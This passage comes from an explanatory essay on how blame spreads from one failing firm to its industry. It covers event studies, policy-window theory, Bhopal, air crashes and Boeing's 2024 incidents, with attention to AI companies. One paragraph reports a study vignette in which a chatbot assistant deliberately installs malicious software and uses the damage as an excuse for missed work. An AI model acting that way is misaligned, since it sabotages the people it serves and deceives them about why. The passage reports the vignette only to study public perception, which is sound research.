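# Does Blame for a Major AI Failure Fall on One Firm or the Whole Industry?

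## What does it mean for blame to fall on one firm or on an industry?

When a technology fails in public, the consequences may stay with the company whose product failed or reach every company in the same business. Economists have studied this mainly through share prices, and political scientists through the laws that follow disasters. Most of their evidence comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

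Outcomes have differed widely. General Motors closed the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept growing. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, reactor construction stalled across the United States.

The word "blame" covers at least five things that can happen after a failure, and they need different measurements over different periods. So it is too simple to say that the firm took the blame in the first case and the industry did in the other.

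| Outcome | What happens | What to measure | Usual period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm exit | The responsible company closes, sells or abandons the line of business in which the failure happened | Closures, sales, withdrawn products | Months to a few years |
| Gains or losses for bystander firms | Companies in the same industry that had no part in the failure gain or lose value | Share prices, borrowing costs, market shares | Days for share prices, a year or more for the rest |
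| New rules for every firm | A legislature or regulator binds the whole industry | Laws and regulations, and the cost of complying | Usually years |
| Sector slowdown | Projects, investment or deployment fall lastingly, beyond the responsible firm | Orders, cancellations, money invested | Years, sometimes decades |
| Collective self-regulation | Rivals set up standards or inspections of their own | Whether a body exists, who joins, whether it disciplines anyone | Months to found, years to judge |

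Several of these outcomes can follow a single event, so blame can fall on both a firm and its industry. Three Mile Island, for example, led to tighter federal rules, an industry-run inspection body and cancelled reactors. If the responsible company closes before new rules arrive, the rules bind only companies that did nothing wrong, though those companies may have gained the closed firm's customers. A new rule can also help large established companies even as it raises their costs, because they can usually bear the increase more easily than newcomers can.

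Where blame appears to fall also depends on when it is measured. Rivals' share prices may be higher a week after an accident, even if the whole field has shrunk and is starting fewer new projects ten years later.

### Blame, liability and regulatory burden

Moral blame, legal liability and regulatory burden can each fall on a different party. Moral blame is a judgement about who did wrong. Legal liability is a duty to pay or accept punishment, and courts decide it by rules that need not closely match wrongdoing. Regulatory burden is the cost of obeying any new rules that follow.

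Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, give the example of food poisoning at a restaurant. The supplier delivered tainted food, the restaurant served it without a system for catching the problem, and a government agency was supposed to regulate food safety. All three are implicated. Suppose that diners blame the restaurant because it is the name they know, a court makes the supplier pay, and the agency orders more inspections of every kitchen in the city. Other restaurants then have to pay for inspections, even though they were neither blamed nor held liable.

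Something similar happened on a far larger scale after the September 11, 2001, attacks. The public was angry at the hijackers and, as Petridou and colleagues note, at the Bush administration for failing to detect the plot. Congress then transferred the entire business of airport passenger screening from private companies to the federal government, regardless of any single company's conduct.

Moral blame can also shift over time. For about three decades, American physicians prescribed opioids in large quantities while people saw addiction as a flaw of individual character, and people came to see it as a failure of institutions only later. People argue over whether a harm is one party's fault or a system's, and they often have a stake in the answer.

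### Measuring the effect on rivals

Spillover is any effect, good or bad, of one company's failure on bystander firms. It has two parts. The contagion effect harms bystander firms because people judge that these firms share the fault or will share the penalty. The competitive effect helps them because customers or investors move to them from the company in trouble.

The distinction comes from research on bankruptcy. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that when a company announced its bankruptcy, its competitors lost 1% of their stock-market value on average. The loss was larger in industries with a lot of debt and in those where the shares of the bankrupt company and its rivals had usually moved together. In industries with few competitors and little debt, the rivals gained value. These figures do not transfer directly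 to accidents, because a bankruptcy mostly gives investors news about demand and costs, while an accident gives them news about safety.

Helwege, studying failures among financial firms, distinguishes two ways that losses spread. Some spread because companies are financially exposed to one another. A lender to a failed carmaker, for example, loses money without anyone thinking worse of lenders. Other losses spread because investors have learned something about the whole industry, and this is the kind that matters for blame.

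The standard tool for detecting either effect is the event study, which measures how far share prices departed from their expected path after an event. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the procedure. The researcher fixes the date of the event and a short window around it, usually including at least the following day, because some news comes out after the stock market has closed. Next comes a choice of companies. For each one, the researcher takes an earlier stretch of trading, for instance the 120 days before the window, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market as a whole. That relationship gives a predicted return for each day in the window. The abnormal return is what is left over:

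abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share tends to follow the market, and α is its average daily drift when the market is flat.

Suppose a bystander firm has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. On the day after a competitor's accident, the market falls 1% and the firm's shares fall 3%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. The next day the market rises 0.5%, the model predicts a rise of 0.6%, and the shares rise 0.9%, so the abnormal return is +0.3%. Adding the two days gives a cumulative abnormal return of −1.5%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of about $150 million, which an event study would attribute to the accident.

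Such a number deserves little trust on its own. MacKinlay warns that a test on one event is unlikely to be useful, and an example in the same article shows why. It uses 600 earnings announcements by the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones index. On the day of the 189 announcements that counted as good news, the average abnormal return was 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104 percentage points, so the effect is clear. But the standard error is that small only because the result averages many announcements. It implies that one company's abnormal return on one such day typically differs from the average by about 1.4 percentage points. Ordinary noise could therefore easily produce the −1.5% over two days in the example above.

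Adding more rivals to a study helps less than one might hope, because a single accident affects them all on the same day and their shares tend to move together for other reasons, so ten rivals are not ten independent observations. Researchers can pool the rivals into a portfolio and treat it as a single share, but if some gain and others lose, the effects can cancel out. Testing each company separately allows for both gains and losses, though MacKinlay cautions that such tests often have little power to detect effects of a realistic size.

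Even a well-measured abnormal return is a net figure, so a rival whose price does not move may have lost as much from contagion as it gained from competition. Because investors price in what they expect, a fall on the first day may already include a guess about laws that are years away. An event study also requires market prices, so it can't be used for a company with no listed shares or bonds.

*Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) lists earlier estimates of how much shareholders lost when their own company was in trouble. They lost between about 22% and 47% in bankruptcies, but less than 1% on average in product recalls and data breaches. So most public failures are minor events for investors even at the company responsible, and detecting any effect on its rivals is likely to require a large sample. In the bankruptcy research, rivals lost 1% on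 average, compared with 22% for the bankrupt firm. But the rivals together are usually worth far more than a company close to collapse, so the sums of money lost may be closer than the percentages suggest.

Besides share prices, another measure is the loan spread, the interest margin that lenders charge companies. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports significantly higher spreads on loans that companies took out or renegotiated in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy. The increase was milder in industries with few competitors, which agrees with Lang and Stulz. Because the two methods cover such different time spans, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

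### Why a disaster alone seldom makes a law

Investors can respond to a failure by the next morning, but new rules need a legislature or a regulator to act. The best-known account of when that happens is political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to Mucciaroni, Kingdon drew on interviews with more than 240 participants in US federal policymaking, mainly in transport and health.

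Kingdon argues that three streams of activity run through government more or less independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem they ought to solve. In the second, experts and advocates develop proposals, often for years and often without a particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. Someone usually has to join the three together. Kingdon calls these people policy entrepreneurs, and they may be legislators, lobbyists, academics or ordinary citizens with a plan and the stamina to push it.

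A disaster draws attention to a problem, but passing a law also requires a bill and enough votes. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch, so the solution generally has to exist before the attention arrives. They write that many windows for policy change open, but most close before anyone can use them.

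In the case of the ozone layer, the streams met late. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, but the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then the United Nations had a negotiating framework in place, the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes, and the Reagan administration, normally hostile to regulation, had come to support a strong treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The burden fell on every producer of the gases, and nobody had needed to blame one company. By contrast, after the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, experts called for better international coordination, but no new binding agreement followed.

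Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has studied how disasters affect political agendas, uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Nobody can tell beforehand which events will change political agendas. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, summarises Birkland's finding that such events do not automatically open a window for policy change. Much depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

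A bill can also reach the agenda and still fail to pass. Later scholars split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem meets a proposal, and a decision window, in which supporters must get that proposal past vetoes and win enough votes from the parties. This is one reason to measure new rules by what legislatures enact and regulators issue, rather than by hearings and draft bills in the months after an accident.

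Kingdon's framework has weaknesses as a forecasting tool. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that researchers apply it loosely and define its central terms in different ways. If an analyst identifies a policy window only because a law passed, using the window to explain the law is circular. The framework is more useful when someone asks before the event whether a worked-out proposal exists and who would push for it.

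Signé's review describes a study by Schiff (2024) of whether discussion of AI on social media shapes the agenda of the US Congress. Public attention led policymakers' attention when the discussion was about AI's economic side, but not when it was about ethics. Khanal and colleagues (2025), also in Signé's review, argue that the largest technology companies now work in all three of Kingdon's streams at once by promoting some problems over others, offering their own products as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research. If so, when a policy window opens, the proposal that is ready may come from the companies it would apply to.

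## Why do people blame companies that had no part in the failure?

A firm that had no part in a competitor's failure can still suffer for it, for two reasons. People may suspect that the firm is as careless or dishonest as the company that failed. Or they may not suspect it but penalise it anyway, because singling out the culprit would take more effort or knowledge than they have. The difference matters because a good inspection report may clear the firm of suspicion but won't exempt it from a tax on the whole industry.

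### How a group's record affects an honest member

The economist Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) explains how suspicion of a group can attach to its individual members. It assumes that outsiders see only part of each member's past behaviour, so they infer the rest from what the group as a whole has done. Outsiders who saw all of a member's behaviour would not need the group's reputation, and if they saw none of it, members would have no reason to protect that reputation.

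In Tirole's model, a customer meets a supplier who may cheat, and offers either an ambitious contract or a cautious one. The ambitious contract is worth H to the customer if the supplier is honest and D if the supplier cheats. The cautious contract is worth h or d. The model assumes that H > h > d > D, so the customer has more to gain from the ambitious contract and more to lose. If p is the probability that the supplier will be honest, the ambitious contract is the better choice on average when

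p > (d − D) / [(H − h) + (d − D)]

If H is 10, h is 6, d is 4 and D is 0, the customer needs p to be above one half.

Suppose that the customer has a 50% chance of hearing about any supplier's past cheating, and that suppliers who have cheated will cheat again. If 30 out of 100 suppliers have cheated, the customer hears about 15 of them. Of the 85 that still look clean, 70 are honest, so p is 82% for any one of them. If 70 out of 100 have cheated, the customer hears about 35, and only 30 of the 65 that still look clean are honest, so p is 46%. An honest supplier therefore wins the ambitious contract in the better group and loses it in the worse one, even though its record is the same in both.

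Tirole also asks what happens after cheating temporarily becomes more rewarding. Members who cheat during that period spoil their records and have less reason to be honest later. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but customers can't tell them from older members, so honesty earns them little and they cheat too. If the group replaces its members slowly enough, it stays corrupt long after the original cheats have gone. A short crackdown does not reverse this in the model, though Tirole presents that result as an example, not a general law.

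The model is about individuals, such as officials in a country or employees of a company. Management researchers later applied the same logic to companies in an industry. It doesn't fit companies perfectly, because a large company has a name and a long public record. But outsiders see much less of its internal safety practices, and a competitor's accident may be some of the best evidence they have about them. If so, suspicion should spread less in industries where inspectors publish reliable results for each company.

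### Penalties for the whole industry

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that companies in an industry share a "reputation commons", which any one of them can damage, just as any one boat can help to ruin a shared fishery. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that such a commons exists only if one company's actions change how observers judge the others. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in 1989, an executive at Amoco, a rival oil company, complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers".

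Firms that had no part in a failure can be penalised even when nobody thinks less of them. A regulator may find one policy for a whole industry easier to administer than a separate policy for each company. American water pollution rules often work this way, and uniform rules also give officials fewer chances to sell favours. In other cases, the authorities don't know who is responsible. The US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee to pay for Superfund, its clean-up programme.

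Campaigners usually know even less than regulators, so they may call for a boycott of a whole class of goods or pick one target more or less arbitrarily. Barnett and King give the example of protests against Nike and Starbucks, whose suppliers had working conditions no worse than those at rivals' suppliers. Any other company in the same industry could have been chosen instead.

Researchers find it hard to separate the effects of these penalties from those of suspicion, because both lower share prices. Barnett and King, who tested their theory on share prices after chemical accidents, acknowledge that earlier financial research had not isolated the mechanism. Accounting fraud makes the two somewhat easier to tell apart. Paruchuri and Misangyi, in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct* (2015), point out that new rules against fraud rarely single out one industry. So if a fraud hurts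 share prices more in the culprit's industry than elsewhere, suspicion is a likelier explanation than fear of regulation.

### Why similarity can help or hurt

People can suspect a bystander firm only if they think of it. Psychologists often describe memory as a network in which recalling one item brings linked items to mind. People also sort companies into categories and judge each one partly by its category, which saves effort but can mislead them. Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, give the example of a 2018 outbreak of E. coli food poisoning from romaine lettuce grown in Yuma, Arizona. Shoppers also avoided other leafy greens until investigators traced the contamination to particular growing regions.

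Paruchuri and Misangyi propose that investors first extend the guilt from the culprit to its industry, then judge how well each company in the industry fits the suspicion. This would explain why some bystander firms lose much more than others. They tested the idea on 725 large American companies and 84 corrections of published accounts in 2004, and the results broadly supported it. Suspicion spread further when investors knew the culprit well. Bystander firms that investors knew well were also more vulnerable, while signs of strong governance gave some protection.

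The more a company resembles the culprit, the more it can lose through the contagion effect, but the more it can also gain through the competitive effect, because the culprit's customers can switch to it more easily. Similarity alone therefore isn't enough to predict which effect will be larger.

Naumovska and Lavie (2021), in *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct*, measured the balance among American software companies. The study covered 242 listed companies between 1991 and 2001, and 16 cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, took action over misleading accounts. They sorted the companies' products into 464 functions and calculated how far each company's range overlapped with that of the accused, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Over the three days around each announcement, the accused companies lost about 31% of their value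 after adjustment for market movements, and their competitors lost an average of about 2% (Naumovska, *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*, INSEAD Knowledge).

The average combines losses and gains that follow a U-shaped curve as overlap with the accused company increases. Raising the overlap from its mean of 0.26 to 0.59 lowered a competitor's abnormal return by about half a percentage point. At higher overlap the losses shrank, and above about 0.9 they became gains. Only five or six of an accused company's roughly 76 competitors were similar enough to benefit. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the closest competitors, while banks and insurers did not, which suggests that investors who compared products in detail saw an opportunity that others missed.

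The exact turning point deserves little weight because it comes from 16 events in one industry. With five or six winners per event, only about 90 observations fall in the region of gains. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* also finds that industry structure matters. Competitors gained from an accusation in less competitive industries and lost in more competitive ones, much as Lang and Stulz found for bankruptcies. The losses mattered more when the accusation was severe and for competitors that were hard for outsiders to assess, as Tirole's theory predicts.

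Those gains were in share prices, but a competitor's reputation can improve too. In 2015 an outbreak of E. coli struck Seattle branches of the Mexican-style chain Chipotle. Paruchuri, Pollock and Kumar (2019), in *On the tip of the brain*, found that reputations improved only for other Mexican restaurants near a Chipotle, and only while the outbreak was prominent in people's minds. The researchers argue that these similar restaurants came to mind easily, and that they compared well because the failure came from practices that set Chipotle apart from its competitors. If people had believed that every Mexican restaurant handled food the same way, the resemblance might have done harm.

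### Blaming the company or the industry

Whether similarity helps or hurts may therefore depend on what people believe caused the failure. Chang and Rim use the term "systemic attribution" for the damaging belief that a failure came from something common to the industry and not from one company. The common factor might be a shared supplier, weak regulation or a bad habit everyone has come to accept.

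Their predictions draw on the psychologist Harold Kelley's account of how people explain behaviour. If one student arrives late, people tend to blame the student, but if many do, they suspect a traffic jam. If the same person misbehaves repeatedly, people attribute it to character. By the same reasoning, similar crises at other firms should spread the blame, while previous crises at the company at fault should keep the blame on that company.

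Chang and Rim tested both predictions in two online experiments. Each had 209 participants in the final sample, split into three groups of roughly 70. Everyone read a mock *Wall Street Journal* article about BrightMingle, an invented maker of solar panels. In one experiment, the company had lied, advertising 32% efficiency for panels that achieved 13%. In the other, it had made a poor product whose efficiency fell from 32% to 12% within a year. The first group read nothing else. The second also read an older article about similar trouble at BrightMingle, and the third also read one describing the problem as widespread in the industry.

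Participants then rated the cause on a seven-point scale from specific to BrightMingle to common across the industry. They also rated, out of seven, how likely other solar companies were to have the same problem. The table shows how much each group differed from the group that read only the main article. The last column adds the direct and indirect effects that Chang and Rim report.

| Type of failure | Extra article | Change in systemic attribution | Change in perceived likelihood at other companies |
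|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | BrightMingle had done it before | −0.67 | −0.51 |
| Deception | The practice was widespread | +0.60 | +0.51 |
| Poor product | BrightMingle had the problem before | −0.53 | −0.14 |
| Poor product | The problem was widespread | +1.51 | +1.22 |

Each extra point of systemic attribution was associated with a rise of about 0.6 points in the perceived likelihood of trouble elsewhere and a fall of 0.2 to 0.3 points in trust in the industry.

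News of similar crises at other firms spread the blame in both experiments. The evidence that a culprit's history protects its competitors is weaker. In the poor-product experiment, the history changed how people explained the crisis but hardly changed their estimate of the risk at other companies. The difference was 0.14, which could easily be due to chance with about 70 people in a group. The article prints two values for the indirect part of that difference, −0.14 and −0.31. The table above uses −0.31, which agrees with the article's other estimates, but the total is close to zero with either value.

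The test of widespread crises is also a little circular, since people who have just read that a problem is common will expect to find it at other companies. Chang and Rim measured systemic attribution without varying it separately, so they cannot rule out that people who already distrusted the industry were more willing to blame it. Their scale also made participants divide blame between the company and the industry, so nobody could blame both fully, although people may well do so after a real disaster.

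Paruchuri and Misangyi's share-price study offers some support from real events. They expected suspicion to spread less when the company at fault had dismissed employees over the misconduct or was already under government investigation. Both give investors someone specific to blame. A public dismissal may therefore help a company's competitors as well as the company itself, whether or not the person dismissed was the real cause.

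### From one AI to all AIs

People may be especially quick to generalise about AI because they tend to see AI systems as all alike. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on mistakes in government services such as disability and unemployment benefits. Participants generalised more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one official's failure to another official.

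Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a common tendency to see outsiders as more alike than members of one's own group. They asked 300 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much various decision-makers belonged to their own group. Human officials averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. Further studies, including one that drew attention to differences within a group, supported perceived sameness as the cause. The perception is often wrong in government, where agencies buy systems from different contractors or build their own. It would be more reasonable for products that share an underlying model or training method.

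Those studies concerned errors, while *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examined deliberate wrongdoing. In its first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to act immorally.

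The bad act raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ to a statistically significant degree. So people generalised from one human assistant to others about as readily as from one chatbot to others, which fits poorly with what Longoni and colleagues found.

A second study, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about much broader groups. Here the results for AIs and humans diverged:

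| Group rated | Measure (1 to 7) | After ordinary conduct | After the bad act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs in general | Likely to act immorally | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | Likely to act immorally | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| AIs in general | Deserve moral concern | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Humans in general | Deserve moral concern | 6.59 | 6.34 |

Both changes for AIs were statistically significant, but neither change for humans was. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it applies only to how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to behave immorally.

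The reason for the difference is also uncertain. The second study differed from the first by naming the assistant, widening the group and asking every participant about both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have stopped people generalising about humans. People have a lifetime of evidence about humanity, so it is not surprising that one dishonest assistant does not change their view of it. They know much less about AI, so a single story can count for more. If so, the effect may weaken as people gain experience of different systems.

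Later experiments mostly extend this work rather than repeat it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. Participants repeatedly chose whether to accept its answer or act on their own. Although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks, participants carried their beliefs about it from one task to the next. A person who finished one task rating its accuracy 10 points higher began the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted.

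Unlike most of the others, this experiment recorded people's choices as well as their opinions, but it involved a single AI. Biswas and colleagues also describe work by Richardson and co-authors that is more relevant to bystander firms. In that work, people who used several algorithms and saw one perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

### From questionnaires to votes, rules and purchases

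Most of these experiments asked people to read a short story, or vignette, and fill in a questionnaire straight afterwards. This method is good for isolating a cause because researchers can change one sentence and leave everything else alone. It is less suited to measuring how large or lasting the effect would be outside the experiment, since participants see one story with no competing news and the other companies can't reply. In the Chipotle study, which tracked a real outbreak, the effect on competitors faded along with public attention.

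Chang and Rim's findings may also not apply to AI, because they chose an unfamiliar industry, solar panels, and an invented company to keep existing opinions from interfering. The public already has opinions about the best-known AI companies and may find it easier to tell them apart. But Paruchuri and Misangyi's results suggest that suspicion spreads further when the company at fault is famous. The AI experiments do not settle this because they compare AIs with humans, not AI companies with each other.

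Voters, regulators and buyers also face decisions that a questionnaire leaves out. A voter who trusts an industry half a point less on a seven-point scale may still care more about housing or taxes. Regulators can demand documents and inspect premises, so they should be better than the public at telling a careless company from a careful one, but they may still write one rule for everybody because it is cheaper to enforce. Buyers have to choose from the alternatives on sale. Someone who has come to distrust every AI system may stop using them, or may need one for work and move to the culprit's closest competitor.

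## Do rivals gain or lose when a competitor has an accident?

Rivals tend to lose when an accident makes the whole industry look dangerous, and to gain when the fault seems to lie with one company whose customers can easily go elsewhere. The average effect on rivals' share prices is usually no more than 1% or 2%. Most of the evidence comes from event studies of chemical accidents, air crashes and product recalls, and some of these studies contradict each other.

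### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, a toxic chemical called methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, making it the deadliest industrial accident on record. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." That view was convenient for Union Carbide, but insurers acted on it too. They became reluctant to cover businesses that handled chemicals, even where the work posed no danger to the public.

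Barnett and King tested whether Bhopal changed how much chemical companies suffered from one another's accidents. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They excluded accidents that hurt nobody or coincided with other company news, as well as Bhopal itself, which was too extreme to compare with the rest. For each of the remaining 92 accidents, they calculated the abnormal returns of other companies over the next five days, using a sample of 735 companies with chemical operations.

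An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the responsible company about 1.4% of its share value, and an employee's death cost it a further 2.6%. The effect on bystander firms in the same branch of the industry depended on the period:

| Period | Average loss to bystander firms |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| After Bhopal (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After the Responsible Care programme began (1990–2000) | Almost nothing |

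The American chemical industry's trade association drew up a set of rules called Responsible Care in response to Bhopal. From 1990, companies had to take part to belong to the association. The first element dealt with openness, and plants gave thousands of tours and told local officials about the hazards. Large companies also helped small ones respond to emergencies, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. But no outside body certified that members obeyed the rules, and earlier research had found that members did not cut their pollution any faster than other companies.

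Barnett and King found no sign that members of the programme lost less than other companies when another company had an accident, whether or not that company was a member. Members should have lost less if investors believed that they were safer.

Before the programme, an accident at a member of the association lowered other companies' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Once the programme existed, it lowered them by about 0.3 points less. Barnett and King suggest that people who had already heard about a plant's risks, and who got a quick explanation when something went wrong, were less likely to treat the accident as a sign of hidden dangers elsewhere. They support this with reports from the time, but it cannot be confirmed from share prices. If they are right, companies that stayed out of the programme received the same protection as those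 that paid for it.

An earlier study suggests that companies that joined Responsible Care got some benefit themselves. *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett, 2007) found that chemical companies' share prices became more volatile after Bhopal, and that the volatility later fell for members but not for non-members. Both results could be true, because volatility reflects price swings from every cause, while the later study measured losses after particular accidents. Membership may have made a company's share price steadier in general without reducing its losses when a competitor had an explosion.

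The rise in spillover after Bhopal is less certain than the fall that followed. Only about 4% of the observations in the later study come from before Bhopal. If each accident contributed a similar number of companies, that is three or four accidents, too few to establish how much spillover was normal before the disaster. Almost four-fifths of the observations come from the years of Responsible Care. Barnett and King checked whether spillover fell because concern about Bhopal had faded with time, and found that the number of days since the disaster added little to the explanation.

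### Air crashes and passengers who switch

After an air crash, some passengers may switch to another airline and others may fly less. The first response helps rivals and the second hurts them. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two by measuring how far each rival's market overlapped with that of the airline that crashed. They then fitted an equation of this form to the rivals' share prices:

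abnormal return of a rival = a + b × overlap

The constant, a, is the predicted return of an airline that does not compete with the crashed airline. Such an airline has no passengers to win from the crashed one, so a negative value of a indicates harm to the whole industry. The slope, b, is how much a rival's predicted return rises as its overlap with the crashed airline increases. Bosch and colleagues found evidence both that passengers switch to rivals and that a crash harms the whole industry.

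Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is −1.2% and b is 3%, and that overlap runs from 0 to 1. A rival with an overlap of 0.1 has a predicted return of −1.2% + 0.3%, or −0.9%. A rival with an overlap of 0.7 gains 0.9%. The break-even point is where the two terms cancel:

overlap = 1.2 / 3 = 0.4

If the average overlap among rivals also happened to be 0.4, their average return would be zero, although most had gained or lost.

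A straight line would have fitted the American software companies in the previous section poorly, because the moderately similar competitors lost most. Airlines may differ because two of them can serve the same cities with different aircraft, crews and maintenance, so a shared route gives passengers an alternative without suggesting a shared fault. If people become a little more suspicious of airlines that share routes with the one that had the accident, the slope understates how many passengers switch.

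*Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals gained when a crash killed few people and lost when it killed many. The airline that crashed lost more as the death toll rose. Ho and colleagues attribute the pattern to news coverage, because a small crash gets little attention, while weeks of reporting on a large one can make people afraid of flying with any airline. If a large disaster doubled the general harm to −2.4% in the invented example, the break-even overlap would rise to 0.8 and few rivals would gain.

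A large crash may hurt rival airlines because people become afraid to fly, but also because investors expect higher insurance premiums and stricter rules for every airline. Fear of flying may pass in a few months, whereas a new rule can raise costs for decades.

Investors can also change their minds once they learn the cause. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) describes a 2015 study by Krieger and Chen of aircraft manufacturers' shares after airline accidents. The shares fell by about 0.5% at first, then kept falling for weeks if the manufacturer might have been at fault and recovered if it was not. An event study that stopped after a few days would have recorded a loss in both cases.

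### Two studies of Boeing's troubles in 2024

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely and nobody died. Researchers disagree about whether the blowout hurt airlines in general.

Cró and colleagues studied this incident and seven later events from the first half of 2024. Six were nonfatal incidents on Boeing aircraft, and one was a report by US accident investigators. The table shows average abnormal returns across all eight events, in windows starting on the trading day before each event.

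| Companies | Over three trading days | Over seven trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +2.11% | +3.86% |
| Embraer | +2.50% | +3.64% |
| All 55 airlines in the sample | −0.48% | −0.80% |
| The 28 airlines with the largest share of Boeing aircraft | −1.47% | −2.21% |
| The other 27 airlines | +1.15% | +1.57% |

Airbus and Embraer, the two rival manufacturers, gained after each of the eight events. Airlines lost slightly on average, but the loss was not statistically significant. Airlines that relied heavily on Boeing lost, while the others appeared to gain. The evidence for that gain was weaker. Low-cost airlines and airlines with poor safety records also did worse than the rest.

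The eight events are not independent. Three of them fell on consecutive trading days in March, so the seven-day windows count much of the same fall in Boeing's shares three times. Cró and colleagues used significance tests designed for overlapping events, but that fall still has a large effect on the averages. The results for groups of airlines also need some caution, because combining the three-day figures for low-cost and full-service airlines gives an average gain of about 0.1%, whereas the article reports an overall loss of 0.48%.

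*The "Blowout Effect"* (Manthey, Beyer and colleagues, 2025) looked only at the door plug and reached a much more negative conclusion about airlines. All nine US airlines in the study lost value over the five trading days from January 8 to January 12, by an average of 7.23%. Boeing lost 14.87% and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that shared responsibility for the failure, lost 16.28%. Airbus gained 5.23%, so the two studies agree that it benefited. Manthey and colleagues infer that a supplier's mistake can seriously damage airlines' reputations.

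Much of that 7.23% was probably unrelated to the door plug. On January 12, the last day of the window, Delta Air Lines lowered its profit forecast for the year. Sharecast News' *Global airline stocks drop as Delta cuts profit guidance* (2024) reports that airline shares fell across the United States and Europe that day. Delta's own shares fell about 9%, and a Standard & Poor's index of airline shares had its worst day in 19 months, according to Air Freight News' *Delta's earnings add more bad news for spiraling airline sector*. Manthey and colleagues had checked *The Wall Street Journal* for competing news and found none they considered relevant.

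The pattern of losses also fits poorly with blame spreading from Boeing. Southwest, which flies only Boeing 737s, though not the model involved, lost the least of the nine airlines, at 3.74%. Frontier and Spirit Airlines, which fly only Airbus aircraft, lost more. If investors had worried mainly about reliance on Boeing, Southwest should have lost more than Frontier and Spirit.

Two choices of method widened the gap between the studies. Manthey and colleagues calculated abnormal returns by subtracting the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from each stock's return. This assumes that every airline's shares normally move one for one with the market (a β of 1 and an α of zero). If an airline's shares usually swing more than the market does, the method counts the extra movement as an effect of the blowout. Cró and colleagues first estimated how each company's shares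 usually moved with the market.

The results also depended on which airlines were studied. US regulators grounded nearly 200 aircraft after the blowout, and over the following weekend Alaska cancelled 330 flights and United 270, so both lost money directly, regardless of their reputations. Among the 55 airlines worldwide, the average loss after the same incident was 0.41% over three trading days and 1.35% over seven, and neither figure was statistically significant. The seven-day window also includes the day of Delta's announcement, so that news cannot explain the whole disagreement.

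### Recalls of drugs and cars

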